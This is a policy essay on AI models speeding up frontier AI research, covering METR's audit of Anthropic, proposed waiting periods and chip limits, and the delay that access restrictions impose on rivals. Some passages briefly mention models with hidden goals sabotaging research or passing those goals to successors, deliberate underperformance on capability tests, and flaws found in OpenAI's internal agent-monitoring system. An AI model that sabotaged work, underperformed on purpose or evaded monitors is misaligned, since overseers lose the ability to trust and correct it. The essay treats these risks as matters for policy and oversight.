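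The real speed-up could be higher if AI also helps with other work, or lower if the extra code is just longer. Agents improved between July and November, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference between 2.8 and 10. The estimates of how much faster individual researchers work are therefore much less reliable than the estimate that progress has roughly doubled.

### When Anthropic met its own threshold

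Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation could plausibly be the reason.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than Anthropic itself did.

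METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

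Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the investor statement is about where the company's research is heading.

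Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own research, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

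These accounts may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models than the October report covered, or using the term loosely. No outside group appears to have examined Google DeepMind's research as METR examined Anthropic's, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

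### Howard's reversal

When Anthropic restricted outsiders' use of Fable 5 for AI research in June, Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite. The laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, he wrote, and everyone else should have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance." His post was only a few sentences long, but it is the most direct proposal for meeting the fourth test, so it is worth spelling out what the argument needs:

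1. The frontier is the best model in existence, so it advances only when somebody builds a better one.
2. The leader can't build a better model without using its current best one.
3. Everyone else can use the leader's model to catch up, but not to overtake.
4. Outsiders can tell which laboratory is the leader and whether it is keeping the agreement.

Only the first premise is true by definition. The second is false, because companies improved their models for years before agents were useful in research. By METR's figures, Anthropic would still progress at about 1.2 times its old rate even without AI help, and Howard's rule would let it keep using its second-best model.

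The third premise is also doubtful. In June, OpenAI and Google had their own ideas, chips and engineers, and were not far behind. If the rule gave them the best research agent while taking it away from Anthropic, one of them would probably overtake Anthropic before long. That would advance the frontier, and the rule would then apply to the new leader.

A simple example suggests how much the rule would slow progress. Suppose a company makes two months of old-pace progress every month if it uses its best model, and 1.2 if it doesn't. The leader stops using its best model when it is four months of old-pace progress ahead of a follower that still uses its own. The follower gains 0.8 months on the leader every month, so it catches up after five months. By then the frontier has advanced by six months of old-pace progress, compared with ten if the leader had kept using its model.

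After that, the two companies take turns. Whichever is ahead slows to 1.2 while the other moves at 2, so if each leads half the time, the frontier advances at an average of 1.6. If five companies are level and take turns, each leads only a fifth of the time and the average rises to 1.84. The rule therefore works best when there is one clear leader, and does little when several companies are close. In reality, progress jumps when a company finishes a new model, and the leader's older models would still help it. Even so, the rule should slow the frontier without stopping it.

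The fourth premise would probably cause the most trouble in practice. Howard's rule applies to the laboratory with the top-ranked model, but nobody can rank a model they haven't seen. A company about to take the lead could use its new model privately for research and let a rival remain the official leader. To stop this, somebody would have to test every company's unreleased models.

Even so, slowing progress from 2 to 1.6 would matter a lot to people who fear a feedback loop. The rule would also make being first less attractive, since the leader would lose its best research tool and its rivals would gain it. The main drawback is that careless laboratories would get the same agent as careful ones. Howard's proposal is therefore a poor choice for someone worried mostly about weak safeguards, but much better for someone worried about a single company pulling far ahead.

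### Should a careful company stay ahead?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to slow progress, but he thinks it matters who leads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies that refuse to build AI either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also thought it reckless to build AI too quickly.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how a careful company is supposed to improve the others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After hearing this a few times, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this pressure works better from the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

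The argument depends on whether a company needs to be in the lead to have this influence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind. In response to that concession, Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is making everyone race towards superintelligence in return for safety practices he considers woefully inadequate.

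A better reason for a careful company to want a lead is that it could slow down later without falling behind. The forecasting group AI Futures Project makes this argument for the United States as a whole in *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China would have no new American models to distil or algorithms to copy. On this view, a lead is useful only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down.

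Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and would postpone it further if its safety work wasn't ready (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He said the company had used the time to move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay goes further than Anthropic's prospectus suggested. Mowshowitz read the prospectus in October and concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. By his account, the company said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this.

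Those commercial pressures are a good reason not to leave the decision to Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and it would benefit greatly from a slowdown that preserved everyone's current position.

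Internal deployment also concentrates power, and restricting customers' access makes this worse. If two companies start level but only one may use the best research agents, then at the rates in the example above, that company would be ahead after a year by almost ten months of progress at the old pace. The gap would grow more slowly between real rivals, which have agents of their own, but a company that keeps its best agent for itself still has an advantage in building the next agent. It could also gain an advantage in hacking or persuasion that no outsider knew about.

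Few people within Anthropic would control that advantage. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to represent the public interest. Even people who trust the founders completely might prefer an outside check, since the founders can change their minds and will one day have successors.

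### Nine months, ninety days or fourteen

A rule could let developers build and sell new models but require them to use older ones for research. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, so under this rule it could use that model for research in early December, but not GPT-6.2 Astra. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, a model nine months behind can complete tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model can.

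The rule would give the public and outside testers months with a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, reversing the usual order. It would also delay the opportunity for a model with hidden goals to sabotage research or pass those goals to its successor. Sceptics should expect the rule to be a fairly small burden, because it would have a large effect only if AI really is accelerating research.

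Amodei proposes a shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

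The table shows the maximum number of generations per year that each wait would allow if building a new model took no time. A generation here means a model that helps build the next one.

| Wait after training | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's current rule) | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 1.3 |

The 14-day rule hardly limits companies at present, because none produces anything like 26 generations a year. It would matter more if AI reduced the time between generations from months to weeks, but that is the situation people fear, and the rule would still allow 26 generations a year, which is very fast. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who thinks companies should stop rather than slow down, makes a similar criticism in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more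 generations will follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months.

The real delay could be smaller still. Anthropic already tests a new model before widespread internal use, and if the tests take two weeks, the wait adds no further delay. Its researchers can also keep using the previous model during the wait.

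To enforce either kind of wait, an auditor would need the date each model finished training, records of which model handled each internal request, and a way to tell which requests were AI research. AI Futures Project would give this job to independent auditors or a government agency with extensive access inside the companies. Amodei also wants outside evaluators with employee-like access.

Training dates are harder to check than they sound because developers often keep training a model after its first release. If further training resets a model's age, companies will avoid harmless updates. If it doesn't, a company could train a nine-month-old model on the outputs of its newest one. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, which leaves open whether its researchers may use an unfinished version before then.

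Classifying the requests is harder, even though an auditor inside the company, unlike an API provider, can read the project plan and interview the researcher. For example, a faster way to generate text is useful both for serving customers and for reinforcement learning, and the auditor has to decide whether work on it counts. An exemption for safety research would create a similar problem, since better monitoring tools can also make agents more capable. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions with practice, and would consider dropping the exemptions if companies abused them.

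### Limits on chips and limits on risk

Counting chips may be easier than interpreting what agents are doing. AI Futures Project also suggests requiring companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable. The group estimates that discoveries from the safety research would contribute about as much to the company's progress as the work on those 5,000 chips.

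This limit is almost the reverse of restricting access, because the developer has to serve customers and can't use those chips for its own research. It also keeps earning money, which makes the limit easier to accept. The group's simplest emergency measure is to raise the customers' share to 100%, which stops all frontier training while the existing models stay on sale.

Auditors would have to confirm that the customers are real, because a developer could sell computing power to a friendly company that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. For the same reason, the proposal would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that hid ordinary research there would be giving it to its competitors. But researchers may avoid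 studying the newest models if publication would reveal how those models work.

A company could also generate large amounts of training data before the limit takes effect, and its staff could keep finding ways to get more out of the remaining 5%. The authorities would have to measure the capabilities of internal models regularly and adjust the shares, while watching for companies that deliberately make their models do badly on the tests.

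The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk instead of chips or dates. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would stop the company from exceeding, say, 1% a month. Such a rule would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design, which a limit on chips doesn't do. But nobody has a proven way to tell a risk of 1% from one of 3%, so companies would keep disputing the estimates. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on chips are cruder but much harder to misuse in this way.

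Companies could agree on some of these limits without waiting for a law. But competitors who agree to produce less may face an antitrust suit, and any company could back out once it thought a rival was cheating.

### What auditors have been able to check

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of these arrangements, and it went well in some respects. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that no outside group had seen before. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it could disclose that Anthropic had removed information from the published version.

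Anthropic decided what the public could read. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This reason is respectable, but it will apply to almost any good evidence about how a company does its research. A regulator could solve part of the problem by reading the evidence in confidence, as METR did, but the public would still have to trust the regulator.

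The company also decided what METR could check. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. A limit on chips depends on knowing this split, so the law would have to compel companies to disclose it.

Auditors who need a company's permission to return have a reason to soften their criticism. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR was open about this, but few people can judge frontier research, and the companies they would audit can pay them far more than an auditor can.

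An auditor who relies on the company's own monitoring can miss whatever that monitoring misses. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents until July, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this. AI Futures Project mentions sources of evidence that are more independent, such as software that proves which program a machine ran and devices that measure traffic between chips. It thinks auditors inside the companies, along with protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties for cheating, would be enough for domestic rules.

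### What the law requires now

Under American law, companies may use their best models for AI research as much as they like. The most relevant statute is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model getting around its developer's oversight. They must also summarize their assessments of those risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

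The act covers risks such as mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes committed by a model without human oversight, and models that evade human control. A company doesn't break the act by doubling the speed of its research, and it doesn't need the state's approval before giving a new model to its researchers.

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers a company that runs thousands of unreleased agents for months to build its next product. The act does require companies to manage serious risks from the most powerful models they sell.

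Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes speed limits and outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, he wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary until Congress passes such a law.

California's SB 53 could make such a promise partly enforceable, because it allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait in its framework, the state could fine it for ignoring the wait. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what four days of agent use by 100 researchers would cost at list prices and OpenAI's median rate. Anthropic could also remove the wait from its framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

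## How much delay the restrictions can buy

Restrictions on customers still let the developer use its own best model, so they can only delay others in getting an equally good research agent. The length of the delay depends on the fastest way an excluded laboratory can get one.

### The fastest of four routes

A laboratory without access to a frontier research agent can train its own model on the agent's outputs, wait for an equally good open-weight model, steal the weights or develop an equivalent by itself. It needs only one of these routes to work. If each takes some number of months, counted from the day the capability first appears in a frontier model, the delay is the smallest of the four numbers:

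delay = min(distillation, open weights, theft, own development)

This section assumes lags of 4 months for distillation, 6 for open weights, 12 for theft and 9 for the laboratory's own development. The figure for open weights falls within the measured range of 3 to 10 months. The other figures are closer to guesses, and the one for theft is little more than a placeholder, since no developer or government appears to have confirmed such a theft.

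| Routes closed completely | Fastest route left | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Distillation | 4 months |
| Theft | Distillation | 4 months |
| Open weights | Distillation | 4 months |
| Distillation | Open weights | 6 months |
| Distillation and open weights | Own development | 9 months |

Stopping distillation entirely, which no developer has come close to doing, adds only two months of delay. Preventing theft adds none in this example, but it is still worth doing because a lucky spy might succeed in a week rather than a year.

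The formula treats the routes as separate, but Anthropic accuses some of the companies that publish the best open-weight models of distilling Claude. Without Claude's outputs, their next open models might come later too. If stopping distillation also lengthened the open-weight lag from 6 to 8 months, the delay would be 8 months, so the measure would add 4 months instead of 2.

Uncertainty about the lags helps the excluded laboratory, because it can try several routes and use whichever turns out fastest. Suppose distillation takes either 2 or 6 months and open weights take either 4 or 8, with equal and independent chances. The average lags are still 4 and 6 months, but the delay is now 2 months half the time, 4 months a quarter of the time and 6 months a quarter of the time, an average of 3.5 months rather than 4.

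The delay also depends on what a laboratory is willing and able to do. A university that obeys Anthropic's terms won't distil or steal the model, so it waits 6 months for open weights. A laboratory that uses false accounts waits 4 months, and a close competitor that can build an equivalent itself waits 2. In this example the restriction delays the university longest, even though restrictions are rarely meant to slow down universities.

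The developer controls part of the distillation lag. The 4 months might consist of two months when only the developer can use the model and two months when rivals collect its outputs and train on them. Postponing the release by another month would lengthen the lag by a month without requiring a better classifier. It would also give the developer another month of exclusive use.

A constant delay doesn't slow the excluded laboratory's progress. If the laboratory gets every new capability four months late, it stays four months behind the frontier but improves at the same rate. Its progress slows only while the delay is growing, for instance in the months after somebody closes off one of its ways of getting access.

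### From months to capability

Being six months behind matters more when models are improving quickly. METR's time horizons, which can measure a lag, also give a rough way to convert one into a gap in capability:

gap = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If horizons double every 4 months, a 6-month lag means the best model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the excluded laboratory's model. If they double every 2 months, it can handle tasks 8 times as long.

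In January METR revised its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, after enlarging its set of tasks. Progress may be faster now, since METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR measured that pace on a general index, not in time horizons, so the last row of the table assumes that the doubling time for horizons has also halved.

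| Doubling time | Gap after 4 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 days | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 131 days | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.3 times |
| About 65 days (assumed) | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 18 times |

The doubling times seem fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons were less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are systematically wrong. But an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons.

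Ratios between time horizons are hard to interpret because equal ratios can reflect unequal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 turned out to be much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship is irregular mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, so this should matter less for current agents, whose horizons are hours long.

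METR has warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Those tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can grade, and METR sets their lengths by timing people who are new to the project. An agent with a horizon 2.8 times as long therefore doesn't do 2.8 times as much research.

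According to Naam, extrapolations from METR's data overstate real horizons at Google by a factor of 41, even more than at OpenAI. He also thinks real horizons are growing more slowly than the extrapolated ones. If he is right about that, the gaps in the table are larger than they would be for real research.

OpenAI's figures suggest how much a 6-month lag could shorten the tasks that agents can handle. Its agents succeeded at 23% of two- to four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in October. If researchers were handing over similar kinds of work in both months, the length of task the agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Doubling every seven months would make a 6-month lag equal to a 1.8-fold gap in task length, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

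### What a fallback takes away

A customer whose request goes to an older model still has a research agent. Suppose the best model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without an agent, and the older model makes it 1.3 times as fast. The customer would then work about 13% slower with the older model than with the best one, and about 33% slower with no agent. A project that takes six months with the best model would take just under seven with the older model and nine with no agent.

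The project takes 13% longer only if the provider diverts all of the customer's work. Anthropic's safeguard on Fable 5 covers only a few kinds of engineering. If those account for a fifth of the project's time, the fallback makes the project only 3% longer.

The loss is even smaller if the 1.5 and 1.3 figures describe how fast researchers work rather than how fast the research advances. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, researchers working 13% slower would find better algorithms only about 7% more slowly.

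A fallback model holds the excluded group back more when the developer's best model improves and the fallback stays the same. If the best model speeds up research 3 times and the fallback still speeds it up 1.3 times, the group works 57% slower than it could with the best model.

### Chinese laboratories since June

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought its safeguards might make it "nearly impossible" for Chinese developers to speed up their own work with the model (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). He was partly right, since the safeguards defeated Zhipu's attempt to distil Fable 5's hacking skills. But Zhipu and Alibaba could still use older Claude models, so the safeguards kept them from some of Fable 5's abilities but did not cut them off from frontier models entirely.

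Black-market prices don't suggest much scarcity either. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) cites an Oxford China Policy Lab finding that proxy services resell Claude on Taobao and Telegram for as little as a tenth of the list price. If the restrictions made access scarce, it would probably cost more than the list price. Proxies may charge so little because they sell customers' conversations as training data or secretly supply a weaker model, but a laboratory that Anthropic refuses to serve can apparently still buy access at a discount.

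The evidence of real delay comes from the autumn, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation and the government had restricted rented chips. Besides the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies whose flagship models are stalling. According to the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), the gap could reach nine months.

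The two causes are difficult to separate. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains little of GLM-5.5's delay so far, unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away before then. The forecasts for 2027 depend much more on chips.

With the lags assumed earlier, a laboratory that can still distil faces a 4-month delay even if the open-weight lag rises from 6 months to 9. The longer lag would make a big difference only to those waiting for open weights. The restrictions therefore have to work on open weights and distillation at once, which may be why the tone of these reports is more alarmed than that of the June reports.

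### Losing access for eighteen days

The June suspension is the only case so far in which nearly everyone lost access to a leading model at once. It probably slowed research only slightly, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. At the assumed speeds, a laboratory that worked 13% slower for 18 days would have lost a little over two days of work. Nobody seems to have measured the actual delay.

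The suspension had a larger effect on how foreign governments and companies viewed relying on American AI. RUSI argues that it showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight if the United States wished. Technology and security executives from several countries signed a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Évian that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

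Microsoft had already promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise would offer some reassurance in a long dispute, but a lawsuit would not have restored Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, when Anthropic had to comply at once.

Europe and Britain were also planning their own AI. The European Commission announced a "technological sovereignty" package that includes support for European AI tools and for the computing infrastructure behind frontier models. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model.

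These plans can't have been mainly a response to the suspension, though it gave their supporters a good example to cite. A legislative package takes far longer than a few weeks to prepare, and other regional projects, such as Latin America's Latam-GPT, were under way months earlier. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring genuine independence, and at the end of the year the strongest models still came from American companies and the strongest open models from Chinese companies.

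### Do substitutes shorten the delay?

Customers who are refused a model, or who fear a refusal, may take their money and engineers elsewhere and so improve the alternatives. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Some of this would happen even without restrictions. American companies, which face no such restrictions, have also been turning to DeepSeek because of its price, according to The Next Web.

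Exclusion shortens the delay only if the extra demand it creates speeds up the fastest route to an equivalent agent. National models mostly affect the lag for a country's own development. If Britain cut that lag from 9 months to 7, but its laboratories could download an equivalent agent after 6, the delay would still be 6 months.

Extra demand for Chinese open models could matter more, because many excluded laboratories use them. But the companies that make these models are short of chips rather than customers, and serving more customers would leave fewer chips for their own researchers. Over several years, the revenue could pay for more chips, including Chinese ones, which RUSI thinks are catching up. Exclusion therefore probably lengthens the delay at first but may shorten it later.

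Whether that is a good trade depends on when the delay is most needed. If exclusion adds two months of delay immediately and better substitutes then remove one month a year, the policy lengthens the delay for the first two years and shortens it after that.

Some forecasters expect the critical period to fall within those two years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Anyone who agrees with this forecast should be willing to give up some influence in 2029 for a two-month delay in 2027, but someone who expects the change to take a decade has good reason to keep foreign customers on American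 models.

This argument supports excluding a few serious competitors, but only weakly supports excluding whole countries. If an order cuts off a Canadian hospital along with a Chinese laboratory, it encourages the hospital to find a substitute. Excluding the hospital doesn't delay any rival model, because the hospital would not have built one.

### Too few chips, and uses for a few months

A laboratory that obtains an equivalent agent may still progress more slowly than the leader if it has fewer chips to run the agents and their experiments. Under Cotra's assumption, a laboratory with as much research labour as the leader but a quarter of the computing power for experiments would improve its algorithms half as fast. If agents do nearly all the work and the laboratory can also run only a quarter as many of them, its pace would fall to a quarter of the leader's.

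The most obvious use for the months before others catch up is defence. Companies with early access can find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers have an agent that can find them. Governments can test a model's abilities in biology, and a developer can move its weights to a better-protected network.

Researchers could also get an unusual amount done in a few months. If Cotra's guess of a tenfold speed-up for Anthropic's researchers is right, four months would provide 40 months' worth of labour. Safety researchers could use that labour well if they got enough of the agents and chips. Agents can't shorten a vaccine trial or a treaty negotiation nearly as much, and the time is worth much less if the leader uses it to build the next model.

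Lifland and colleagues want companies to use the delay for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They also expect that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the weights. In that case, the 12 months assumed for theft would be far too long for the most important model. If China could steal the weights within a month, the restrictions would delay it by at most a month, no matter how well developers checked their customers or blocked distillation.
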